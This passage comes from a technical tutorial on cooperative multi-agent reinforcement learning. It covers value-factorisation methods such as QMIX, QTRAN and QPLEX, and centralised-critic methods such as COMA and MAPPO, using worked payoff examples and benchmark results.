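At p = 0.75 the reward must be more than twice the penalty, and at p = 0.9 more than eight times. Liu and colleagues apply this condition to QMIX too, but it describes a learner that ranks actions by their average payoffs, and QMIX can do better than such a learner. For example, a game that pays 2 if both agents choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B is non-monotonic, because the best reply to A is A and the best reply to B is B. QMIX's best fit still gives the correct value of 8 for (B, B) and replaces the other three payoffs with their average, 4/3, so both agents choose B.

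### A game that QMIX gets wrong

Son and colleagues devised a harder game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team gets 8 if both choose A, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites it as the standard example of a game with no monotonic decomposition.

Suppose the agents act at random, so that the data contain all nine joint actions equally often. The average payoff is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 for A, and (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4 for B or C. An additive learner therefore ranks A last. Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on such data for 20,000 steps:

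| Joint action | Payoff | VDN, by the formula | VDN, as trained | QMIX, as trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.2 | −5.4 | −8.1 |
| Exactly one chooses A | −12 | −4.9 | −4.7 to −3.9 | −8.1 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.6 | −3.6 to −3.0 | about 0 |

QMIX learned one value for all five joint actions that include A, close to −8, the average of their payoffs (one of 8 and four of −12). Its other values were correct, but its agents also avoided A, and both teams got 0.

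In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) use this game to argue that even the best monotonic fit leads to the wrong choice. The fit they show has −12 for all five joint actions with A, which gives a squared error of 20² = 400. This cannot be the best fit, since the values QMIX learned have an error of about 16² + 4 × 4² = 320. A function with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else has an even smaller error, 8 × 6² = 288. It is monotonic, and its best joint action is (A, A), the right choice. Checking the possible rankings of the three actions shows that no monotonic function fits better.

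In this game, QMIX could represent the right choice, but training did not find it. The averages probably push A's utilities down early, and the mixing network then adapts to that ranking. The general argument in *Weighted QMIX* still holds, though. If we add a fourth action D with the same payoffs as B and C, the best fit with the right choice has an error of 518, while a fit that ranks A last has an error of only 343.

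More realistic data do not necessarily help. Hu and colleagues raised the top payoff to 12 and let the agents mostly follow their own utilities during training. QMIX then learned a value of −12 for (A, A), and its agents again received a payoff of 0.

### QTRAN: two estimates tied together

QTRAN trains an unrestricted network Q on the joint actions, alongside ordinary utilities and an offset V that does not depend on the actions. The utilities have to satisfy two conditions:

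Q_1 + … + Q_n + V = Q for the joint action that the agents themselves would choose

Q_1 + … + Q_n + V ≥ Q for every other joint action

Together these imply IGM. The value Q of any joint action is at most the sum on the left. That sum is highest at the joint action the agents choose, where it equals Q, so no other joint action has a higher Q.

In the game above, QTRAN learned utilities of 3.84 and 4.16 for A, which add up to the correct 8. When only one agent chose A, the sum was between 1.9 and 6.1 instead of −12. This error is harmless because only Q has to be accurate, while the sum just has to be highest for the best joint action.

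QTRAN enforces its conditions by adding a penalty to the training error whenever one fails, which does not guarantee that they will hold. The second condition is also very loose, since a terrible joint action may have a sum just below that of the best joint action. A variant, QTRAN-alt, tightens this condition by requiring the two sides to be equal for at least one of each agent's actions, whatever the teammates do.

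Son and colleagues tested both versions on a hunting game in which the team loses points if a predator catches the prey alone. With four predators and the highest penalty, the basic version never reached a positive score, while QTRAN-alt kept improving over 10 million steps. On SMAC, however, Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning in fairly easy battles, and that the basic version was slightly more stable than QTRAN-alt. Amato notes that QTRAN's proofs are commonly misread. They show that the method satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every joint value for which IGM is possible.

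### Weighted QMIX: caring less about bad actions

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network but multiplies each squared error by a weight w, which is 1 for promising joint actions and a small number α for the rest. A team only needs the best joint action to have the highest value, so accuracy on the others matters less. The central version counts only the best joint action as promising, while the optimistic version counts any joint action that Q_tot currently undervalues.

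In the four-action game with central weighting and α = 0.1, the error of the fit that makes the right choice falls from 518 to 52. Any fit that ranks A last now has an error of at least 150, because (A, A) still counts in full. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove for both versions that the joint action that maximises Q_tot is the best one if α is small enough.

That turns out not to be quite enough. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found payoffs for which the agents abandon the best joint action whatever the value of α. A small example shows how this can happen:

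| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 chooses A | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −10 | 0 |

If agent 2's utilities rank A first, the bottom row is in the wrong order, and the best fit sets both of its entries to −5, with a weighted error of 50α. If they rank B first, the fit can set both entries in the top row to 4, with a weighted error of only 4α. The second fit is better for every α. Its Q_tot has tied maxima at (A, A) and (A, B), but agent 2's utilities select B, so the team gets 2 instead of 4.

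Weighted QMIX also needs a second, unrestricted value network with its own agent networks, which supplies the targets and helps to identify promising actions. In a hunting game with eight agents and a penalty of 2 for a lone capture, both versions learned the task faster than QTRAN, while QMIX failed. Weighted QMIX also coped better than QMIX with long periods of random exploration on SMAC. It did worse than QMIX in the battle of 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings, partly because of the design of the extra network.

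### QPLEX: the whole IGM class

QPLEX, which dates from 2020, builds IGM into the network without making Q_tot monotonic. As Hu and colleagues summarise the design, it splits Q_tot into a value for the state and a joint advantage, and restricts only the advantage. An agent's advantage A_i is its utility for an action minus its highest utility, so it is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for any other. Then

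Q_tot = V(s) + λ_1(s, a) A_1 + … + λ_n(s, a) A_n

The weights λ_i must be positive, so any departure from the agents' own choices lowers Q_tot. Because the weights may depend on the whole joint action, Q_tot can fall by whatever amount the payoffs require.

This is enough to represent all nine values in Son's game exactly. With V = 8 and advantages of 0 for A and −1 for B and C, Q_tot is 8 when both agents choose A. If exactly one agent chooses A, a weight of 20 on the other's advantage gives Q_tot = 8 − 20 = −12. If neither does, a weight of 4 on each advantage gives Q_tot = 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

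QPLEX needs a more complicated network to achieve this, and training may not find the right solution even when the network can represent it. QPLEX also failed the eight-agent hunting game in *Weighted QMIX*, although its network can represent every payoff in that game.

### A convergence theorem and its conditions

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the full IGM class converges to the optimal joint values from any starting point. They use the same idealised training in rounds as in their analysis of VDN. If every agent knows the state, any table of targets has an IGM decomposition in which each agent gets a utility of 1 for its part in the best joint action and 0 for every other action. Each round therefore fits its targets exactly, whereas VDN's imperfect fit could make its values diverge. With an exact fit, training becomes ordinary Q-learning on joint actions, which multiplies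 the largest error by at most γ per round.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The data must contain every joint action in every situation, although the agents need not have chosen their actions independently.
- Each agent's current observation must be enough to identify the state.
- Each round must find the best possible fit, which a limited number of gradient steps may not do.

The second condition excludes most of the problems CTDE was designed for. Wang and colleagues adopt it because no algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy for general Dec-POMDPs that have no time limit. In their experiments, only QTRAN and QPLEX learned well from recorded StarCraft battles, but each agent's observation included the global state.

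Tao and colleagues see the practical problem in the third condition. In Weighted QMIX and QPLEX, the training loss depends on which joint action the agents currently prefer. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if the agents still prefer it after training minimises the resulting loss. QPLEX can have several suboptimal stable points, and a team that starts near one stays there.

### Recent successors

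Tao and colleagues respond with a method that chooses in several rounds. In the first round, the agents learn from the joint values as they are. In each later round, the target is the improvement over the previous round's choice, with anything worse set to 0. Their example is a version of Son's game in which the reward is 3 for (B, B) and 5 for (C, C). If the first round settles on (C, C), the second round's targets are 8 − 5 = 3 for (A, A) and 0 for everything else. The −12s around the best action are now 0s, so a monotonic fit can find that action.

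In an eight-agent hunting game with a penalty of 5 for a lone capture, this method performed best, while the older methods mostly learned not to attempt a capture. But each agent's network takes the whole team's choice from the previous round as input, and a joint value network determines when the rounds stop, so the agents would have to exchange information before every action. Strictly decentralised execution does not allow this.

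Hu and colleagues instead drop QMIX's requirement that weights be non-negative. Their agents learned all nine payoffs in the 12-point version of Son's game and chose A. Without the IGM guarantee, the agents' separate choices may not give the maximum that the training target needs, so the target uses the next action that the team actually took. Their stability proof covers only games with a single state. It also assumes that some agent can improve a bad joint action by switching alone. In Son's game, neither agent can improve on (B, B) this way, and switching to A lowers the payoff from 0 to −12. The agents' success in that game is therefore an experimental result that the proof does not explain.

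Another line of work prepares teams for an environment that differs from the simulator. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) extends IGM to the worst case over a set of possible environments. If each agent plans only for its own worst case, the agents' cautious choices may not fit together, because the worst environment for one agent may not be the worst for another.

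QMIX itself has aged well on the benchmark that came with it. Tao and colleagues compared seven methods on SMAC and counted the battles in which each came out best or worst, with ties allowed:

| Method | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tao and colleagues' method | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q, another monotonic method | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ, which adds a correction to a monotonic function | 3 | 1 |
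| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

The three best-known attempts to go beyond monotonic mixing did worse than QMIX here. Tao and colleagues note that one unit's action in one step has little effect on the outcome of a battle, so SMAC suits monotonic methods. Hu and colleagues report that their unrestricted version clearly outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN in three hard SMAC battles and three football tasks. However, their version also had a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states and a different training target, so the lead cannot be attributed to the missing restriction alone. In both comparisons, the researchers were testing their own method.

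## Centralised critics: COMA, MADDPG and MAPPO

QMIX and its relatives choose actions by comparing utilities, so Q_tot must have a form that the agents' separate choices can maximise. Centralised-critic methods avoid this requirement by using two kinds of network. Each agent has an actor, a policy that turns its local history into action probabilities. During training, a critic estimates the team's future reward from inputs that may include the global state and every agent's history and action. The algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the actors and discards the critic after training.

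Training never requires a search for the joint action with the highest value, so the critic can have any form. It can learn all nine payoffs in Son and colleagues' game, including those that a monotonic function cannot fit. But the actors still choose separately, and even an accurate critic does not always lead them to the best joint action.

### How a critic changes a policy

After agent i takes action a_i, a policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters θ_i of its actor:

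change in θ_i ∝ A · ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i)

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. The advantage A measures how much better things went than expected, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The simplest centralised critic estimates V(s), the expected return from global state s. The advantage is then

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

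and every agent receives the same number.

Without a critic, learning from a shared reward becomes very noisy as the team grows. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, illustrate this with N agents that each choose 0 or 1 at random. Suppose the team scores only if all of them choose 1. A single attempt then points the policies in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, which is about one in a thousand for ten agents. (The paper's own version rewards any unanimous choice, but in that case the pulls towards all 0s and all 1s cancel at the start, so there is no right direction to find.)

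### COMA: what if one agent had acted differently?

A shared advantage also rewards agents that did not contribute. Suppose agent 2 is carrying an item and delivers it with probability 0.4, which earns the team 5 points, while agent 1 wanders elsewhere. If we ignore later rewards, the expected return is 0.4 × 5 = 2. When agent 2 delivers the item, both agents receive an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3, so agent 1's wandering becomes more likely too. These false signals cancel out over many steps, but they slow learning.

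Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed COMA to remove them. COMA's critic estimates Q(s, a) for the joint action, and each agent gets its own advantage:

A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, (b, a_−i))

The sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken, while the teammates' actions a_−i stay fixed. In the example, agent 2's baseline is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 and its advantage is 3. The team earns 5 points whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1's baseline is 5 and its advantage is 0.

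COMA's baseline is based on difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action. Computing difference rewards normally requires extra simulations and a sensible default. COMA instead estimates the comparison with its critic, and averages over the agent's own policy rather than using a default action. The baseline does not depend on the action agent i took, and the agent's action probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on the different actions cancel and the average update is unchanged.

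The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and produces one value for each action of agent i, which reduces the computation needed. For five agents with ten actions each, it has ten outputs instead of 100,000, one for every joint action.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the original StarCraft, with 35 training runs per method. They restricted each unit's view to its firing range, which made the battles much harder. A simple script that advances and concentrates fire won 98% of the five-Marine battles with a full view and 66% with the restricted view.

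| Battle (same units on both sides) | Script | Better of two local critics | Central V | Central Q and V | COMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 Marines | 35% | 56% | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 Marines | 66% | 63% | 67% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 Wraiths | 70% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots | 63% | 27% | 36% | 39% | 47% |

The "central Q and V" variant has the same kind of critic as COMA but uses V(s) as the baseline, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of the counterfactual comparison, which added between 4 and 10 points. The benefit of centralising the critic is less certain, because the local critics shared layers with the actors while the central ones were separate networks. In the last battle, the script won 63%, more than any learned method averaged, although COMA's best team won 65%. Foerster and colleagues also concluded that exploration,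 rather than the central critic, limited COMA in larger teams.

### MADDPG: one critic per agent

MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues published at about the same time, gives every agent its own critic Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N), where x contains at least all the agents' observations. With separate critics, the agents can have different rewards, so the method also works for opponents. It suits continuous actions such as forces. Each actor outputs one action, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in that action would affect Q_i, then adjusts the actor to raise Q_i. In one test, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and has to direct a listener to it. MADDPG's listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent method it extends. Listeners trained with single-agent methods learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks.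 Lowe and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too inconsistent, since a speaker that names the right landmark still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way. MADDPG's critic takes the listener's action as an input, so it can distinguish the speaker's mistakes from the listener's. However, the critic's input grows with every additional agent.

### MAPPO step by step

MAPPO, or multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, has largely replaced COMA and MADDPG as the standard centralised-critic algorithm. It applies PPO, a popular single-agent method, to a team with almost no changes. The version described here comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021).

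The actor takes in the agent's latest observation and, in the recurrent version, a summary of its local history. It outputs a probability for each action. The critic takes in global information and outputs a single number, V(s). If all the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, they share one actor and one critic.

MAPPO calculates the advantage over several steps with a method called generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the one-step errors

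δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and adds them up with decreasing weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the advantage depends only on the next reward and the critic's estimates, so any mistake by the critic directly affects it. With λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel, leaving the return the team obtained minus V(s_t), which is correct on average but noisy. With typical values of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error ten steps ahead has about 54% of the weight of the current one.

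PPO's main contribution is to limit how far one update can change a policy. For each recorded action, the algorithm computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and maximises the clipped objective:

ρ = π_new(a_i | h_i) / π_old(a_i | h_i)

L = min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε = 0.2 and an action had a probability of 0.5. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.4 and stays flat below that. A small bonus for randomness in the policy keeps the agents exploring.

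The limit applies to each agent separately. If five agents each make their part of a joint action 20% more likely, the joint action becomes 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as likely, so the team's behaviour can change much faster than any one agent's.

One training iteration runs as follows:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies. The algorithm records states, observations, actions, action probabilities and shared rewards.
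2. The critic estimates the value of every recorded step, and the algorithm calculates the advantages and the discounted returns.
3. The algorithm goes through the batch several times. Each time it adjusts the actor to raise the clipped objective, and adjusts the critic to bring its estimates closer to the returns. The critic's updates are clipped too.
4. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policies.

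In Yu and colleagues' tests, PPO needed a similar amount of experience to QMIX. Many researchers had expected it to need far more, because QMIX, unlike PPO, keeps learning from thousands of old episodes.

MAPPO's performance depends heavily on the details of step 3. Yu and colleagues recommend at most ten passes through the data on hard tasks, and advise against splitting the batch into smaller parts. With four parts, MAPPO failed on every StarCraft battle they selected for this test. They also recommend keeping ε below 0.2 and rescaling the critic's targets to a steady range. They explain that limiting passes and clipping reduces non-stationarity, because smaller policy changes give each agent's teammates less to adapt to.

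MAPPO does not use COMA's counterfactual comparison, so its credit assignment remains crude. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents both try a new action. Agent 1's new action alone would have an advantage of 5, agent 2's alone −5, and both together −5. A shared advantage of −5 discourages both actions, even though agent 1's was good. COMA's formula would give agent 1 an advantage of 0 and agent 2 an advantage of −10. Ji and colleagues instead divide the shared −5 so that every subset of agents gets roughly the credit its actions deserve, for example 2.5 for agent 1 and −7.5 for agent 2. They report that this works better than the methods they compared it with, including on StarCraft and football. The example somewhat overstates the problem, because −5 comes from a single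 sample. Agent 1's action still has an advantage of 5 when averaged over what agent 2 normally does, so sharing the advantage makes learning noisier but does not push it in the wrong direction.

### MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX on the benchmarks

Independent PPO (IPPO) differs from MAPPO only in its critic, which takes just the agent's local information as input. The actors, shared reward and clipped objective are the same. Like MAPPO, IPPO normally shares parameters between agents, so it still uses some centralised training.

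Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult SMAC battles. On 6h_vs_8z, in which six Hydralisks face eight Zealots, IPPO won 60% of the time, compared with the 9% then reported for a version of MAPPO. Giving IPPO's critics the full state made them substantially worse on several hard battles.

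Yu and colleagues got very different results for MAPPO a year later. The table shows median win rates over six training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 88.3% (3.7) | 84.4% (33.3) | 9.4% (2.0) |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 93.8% (2.4) | 69.5% (11.8) | 39.1% (9.8) |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 100% (1.2) | 98.4% (3.1) | 84.4% (2.5) |
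| 5 Marines against 6 | 89.1% (2.5) | 87.5% (2.3) | 75.8% (3.7) |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 90.6% (2.8) | 86.7% (7.3) | 87.5% (2.6) |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 84.4% (34.0) | 82.8% (19.1) | 82.8% (5.3) |

MAPPO's lead over IPPO on 6h_vs_8z is much smaller than the spread between IPPO's runs, so it isn't evidence that centralising the critic helps. The only clear gap in the table is in the battle of 27 Marines against 30. MAPPO's score on 6h_vs_8z rose from 9% to 88% between two implementations. How researchers implemented and tuned the algorithm mattered more than what the critic could see.

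The same applies to QMIX. Yu and colleagues searched as many settings for it as for MAPPO. Their QMIX won 84.4% of battles with 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings and 92.2% with 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings. Rashid and colleagues had reported 1% and 58% in 2020. Yu and colleagues also trained for up to 10 million steps, so tuning may not explain the whole improvement. With 27 Marines against 30, their QMIX did worse than the earlier one. The ranking of methods in one paper may therefore not hold in another.

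Hanabi gives better evidence for a central critic. A player's local observation leaves out its own cards, but MAPPO's critic also receives them. The table shows average scores out of 25 for teams whose members trained together and so could develop their own conventions for hints.

| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | VDN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.71 |
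| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 21.28 |

IPPO is slightly ahead with two players, but MAPPO's lead grows steadily to 2.29 points with five. Some of these averages come from only three training runs, but the trend is consistent.

In Google Research Football, MAPPO scored in 88% of three-against-one attacks and QMIX in 8%. Each agent observes the whole pitch in this test, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm here.

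### What a central critic does not fix

In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) explain why the gap between central and local critics is often so small. They prove that if both critics are accurate and work from histories, they change the policies in the same way on average. A central critic therefore cannot solve a coordination problem that a local one cannot.

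When the two robots that must both declare "done" face each other and the partner declares with probability 0.25, they learn to wait with either a local or a central critic. A local critic learns the same averages as independent Q-learning, −5 for declaring and −3.25 for waiting. A central critic has the correct value for every joint action: 10 when both declare, −10 when only one does and −1 when neither does. Averaging these values over the partner's choices also gives −5 for declaring and −3.25 for waiting, so waiting still has the higher expected value.

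COMA's baseline doesn't help here either. Declaring gets an advantage of 15 or −6.75, depending on the partner, which averages about −1.31. Waiting gets −5 or 2.25, which averages about 0.44. The gap between these averages is 1.75, the same as the gap between −5 and −3.25 without the baseline.

In the example, the local critic gives −5 every time the robot declares, while the central critic's values jump between 10 and −10, so the policy receives a noisier signal from the central critic. But when the partner's habits change, the local average is wrong until the critic catches up, whereas the central values stay correct. (In longer tasks the central values would shift too, because they depend on what the team does later.) In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lyu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between noisier policy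 updates and less accurate values, and do not expect either type of critic to be better on every task. In their experiments, most tasks showed no significant difference, but local critics did better where a task rewarded stable policies.

Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO with a separate actor and critic for each agent. Its win rate fell from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z, and from 90.6% to 13.0% in a battle of 10 mixed units against 12. In these battles, pooling all the agents' experience in one network made far more difference than the information given to the critic. IPPO pools experience in the same way, so its success does not mean that centralised training is useless.

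Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add two other explanations. The first is that clipping was essential, since IPPO did poorly without it on all six battles they checked, and lowering the learning rate was no substitute. They also suspect that SMAC rarely requires several agents to change their actions at the same time, because a battle lets them adapt to one another step by step. IPPO failed on a simpler game that does require this.

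### Choosing what the critic sees

A critic that takes in more information is not always better. Yu and colleagues compared four inputs for MAPPO's critic on SMAC:

| Critic input | Drawback | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All local observations joined together | Very long for large teams, and omits anything no agent sees | Poor, especially with many agents |
| SMAC's global state | Omits details such as the agent's identifier and available actions | Better, but weak in harder battles |
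| Global state plus the agent's own observation | Repeats some information | Strong |
| The same with repeats removed | Someone has to work out which features overlap | Strong, and the best in a few battles |

The MAPPO paper also compared inputs for the critic after a unit dies. Leaving the rest of the battlefield in the input produces combinations that are rare in the data. Replacing everything except the agent's identifier with zeros worked much better.

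Lyu and colleagues analyse a more basic flaw in using the global state alone. The actors have to act on histories, but a state-based critic gives the same value to every history that leads to the same state. Suppose the two robots face each other without knowing it, and one emits a signal. The headings don't change, so the critic's estimate doesn't either. If V(s) = 5 and γ = 0.9, the one-step advantage of emitting is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −1.5, which includes no benefit from the signal. A critic that takes in the histories can learn to assign a higher value once the partner has received the signal. If its estimate rises from 2 to 8, the advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 4.2.

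Lyu and colleagues prove that this bias can be arbitrarily large, and advise against state-based critics in tasks where agents have to gather information. They also note that COMA's convergence proof holds only if the agents observe the full state. The problem is easy to miss in popular benchmarks because so little of the state is hidden from the agents. They recommend a critic that takes both the histories and the state as input. This removes the bias but makes updates even noisier, a trade-off they usually found worthwhile. Where no simulator is available, they suggest local critics as the default.

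### Training a central policy first

MAPPO uses global information only to evaluate actions. Some newer methods also use it to choose actions during training, through a central policy that the separate agents then learn to imitate.

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, show why simply imitating a central policy can fail. In their example, three agents each name a number, and the numbers must add up to 10. If agents with separate policies all name 3, the total is 9, and if they all then switch to 4, it is 12. A central policy can avoid this by letting the agents choose in turn. The first picks 3 or 4 at random, the second picks 3, and the third picks whatever number brings the total to 10. But agents that copy this policy and act separately can only reproduce how often each of them picked each number. The first and third agents then pick 3 or 4 at random, independently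 of each other, so the team succeeds only half the time.

Their method, MAGPO, keeps the central policy, or guider, close to something separate agents can carry out. Each round has four steps:

1. The guider plays, with agents choosing in turn and taking earlier choices into account.
2. The algorithm improves the guider by reinforcement learning.
3. It adjusts the separate policies to match the improved guider as closely as they can.
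4. It resets the guider to the separate policies, so the next round starts from behaviour the team can reproduce.

Li and colleagues prove that the separate policies never get worse from one round to the next if every agent observes the full state and the algorithm can compute each step exactly. They don't prove that these policies reach the best joint policy. The practical version replaces the reset with a penalty, which applies when the guider's probability for an action differs from the separate policy's by more than a factor of δ.

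MAGPO outperformed MAPPO and the other decentralised methods in the comparison on 32 of 43 tasks, with ten training runs per task. On 20 tasks it also beat two methods that still control the agents centrally after training. Its lead over plain imitation was large in a number game like the one above and in a simulated warehouse. The best δ depended on the task. A tight limit helped in the number game, where the guider tended to find strategies that separate agents could not copy, but it slowed learning in a warehouse task where copying was easy. MAGPO also depends on a good guider, since the separate agents performed badly on tasks where the central method did.

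*CtoD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2026) moves agents gradually from centralised to decentralised control during training, and an extra module controls how quickly this happens. The paper reports competitive results on SMAC, including on coordination tasks that are difficult for standard CTDE methods.

### Teams of language models

Joint training of language models uses the same ideas in a simpler form. MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation), a 2025 algorithm, has no critic. The models attempt the same task several times, and the average team reward across these attempts serves as the baseline. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the baseline is 0.5, so every model gets a positive advantage for its responses in the two successful attempts and a negative one for its responses in the other two.

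The shared reward and this comparison are the centralised parts of training. After training, each model responds only to its own prompt. If the models send each other messages, that prompt can include much of what the teammates have seen, so a model can act on far more than its own observations. As in MAPPO, a model that contributed nothing to a successful attempt gets as much credit as the one that did the work.

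The 2026 experiments that Amato describes reintroduced the central critic for such teams, and it helped mainly on long tasks with rare rewards. This fits Lyu and colleagues' theory that accurate central and local critics have the same average effect on the policies. A central critic can therefore have an advantage only where accurate values are hard to learn.

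## How agents coordinate without communicating

After training, agents act without the mixing network or central critic, so whatever coordinates them must be in their separate policies or in what they observe. The simplest task that shows the problem is the XOR game, which Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2 once, without observing anything. The team scores 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise.

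Two joint policies are perfect. Either agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2, or the other way round. The task favours neither, but the agents can't mix them. If each flips a fair coin, they choose different actions only half the time and score 0.5 on average. A central controller could flip one coin for both agents, but separate policies have no shared coin, so training has to settle on one of the two solutions.

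Suppose agent 1 chooses action 1 with probability p, and agent 2 does so with probability q. The expected score is

R = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q. If both agents start at exactly 0.5, every slope is zero and there is nothing to learn. But if q happens to start at 0.6, the slope for p is −0.2, so policy-gradient training lowers p. Once p is below 0.5, the slope for q becomes positive and q rises too. The team ends up with agent 1 on action 2 and agent 2 on action 1. Had q started at 0.4, it would have ended up with the opposite arrangement. The choice between the two solutions depends on the random numbers in the networks at the start.

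The value decomposition methods VDN, QMIX and QPLEX can't represent the XOR payoffs because of IGM. If agent 1's utility is higher for action 1, IGM forces Q_tot below its maximum for every joint action in which agent 1 takes action 2, including one that is truly worth 1. If each agent's utilities tie, all four joint actions tie. When Fu and colleagues used mostly greedy exploration in training, the methods still learned a value of about 1 for one of the two perfect joint actions, which is all the team needs. But their values for the other joint actions could be far off.

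### What breaks the tie

Two agents with the same weights, the same input and no identifier must choose each action with the same probability. If they have two actions and score 1 only when they choose different ones, their expected score is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that each agent chooses the first action. This is never more than 0.5, and neither more training nor a better critic can raise that limit. The problem gets worse with more agents. If four agents must choose four different actions from four options, only 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed, and identical agents can do no better than choosing uniformly at random, which succeeds about 9% of the time.

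Agents with separate weights can act differently because their networks start from different random numbers. If the agents share one network, an identifier gives that network a different input for each agent. Different observations have the same effect, for example when one agent sees that it is on the left and the other sees that it is on the right.

Fu and colleagues tested this on a longer version of the XOR game. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must wait while the other crosses. The researchers encoded the observations so that both ends look the same. The scores are averages over three training runs, and −0.48 is the best possible.

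| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, separate weights | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, shared weights with identifier | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, shared weights without identifier | −0.64 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 |

In the paper's example of a team with separate weights, agent 1 always crosses first. This is a convention, since the team would do just as well if agent 2 always went first. The identical agents lost fairly little, presumably because they can move at random until one gets ahead, and from then on they see different things.

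Identifiers can also matter a great deal in larger tasks. In the StarCraft battle of 5 Marines against 6, agents with shared weights won 89% of the time with identifiers and 35% without. In the battle of 10 mixed units against 12, removing identifiers made almost no difference, perhaps because the units already differ in type. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won only 44% of the Marine battles with separate weights, which give up the benefit of pooled experience.

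### Fixed roles and memorised routines

Fixed roles, such as "Agent 1 crosses first", can be enough to coordinate a whole task if it always starts from the same position and involves no randomness. Some optimal joint policy then needs only the agent's number and the time step, so each agent plays back a list of actions. Researchers call such a policy open-loop because observations do not influence it.

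In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether open-loop teams could win the original SMAC battles. They trained MAPPO agents that saw only their own ID number and the time step, then tried QMIX on the battles that MAPPO had not fully solved this way.

| Open-loop result | Battles |
| --- | --- |
| MAPPO did as well as with full observations | 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same; two other evenly matched battles |
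| High win rates, but well below those with full observations | 8 Marines against 9; 27 Marines against 30 |
| QMIX did well | 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings; 10 mixed units against 12 |
| Neither learned a good policy | 5 Marines against 6; 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots; 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 |

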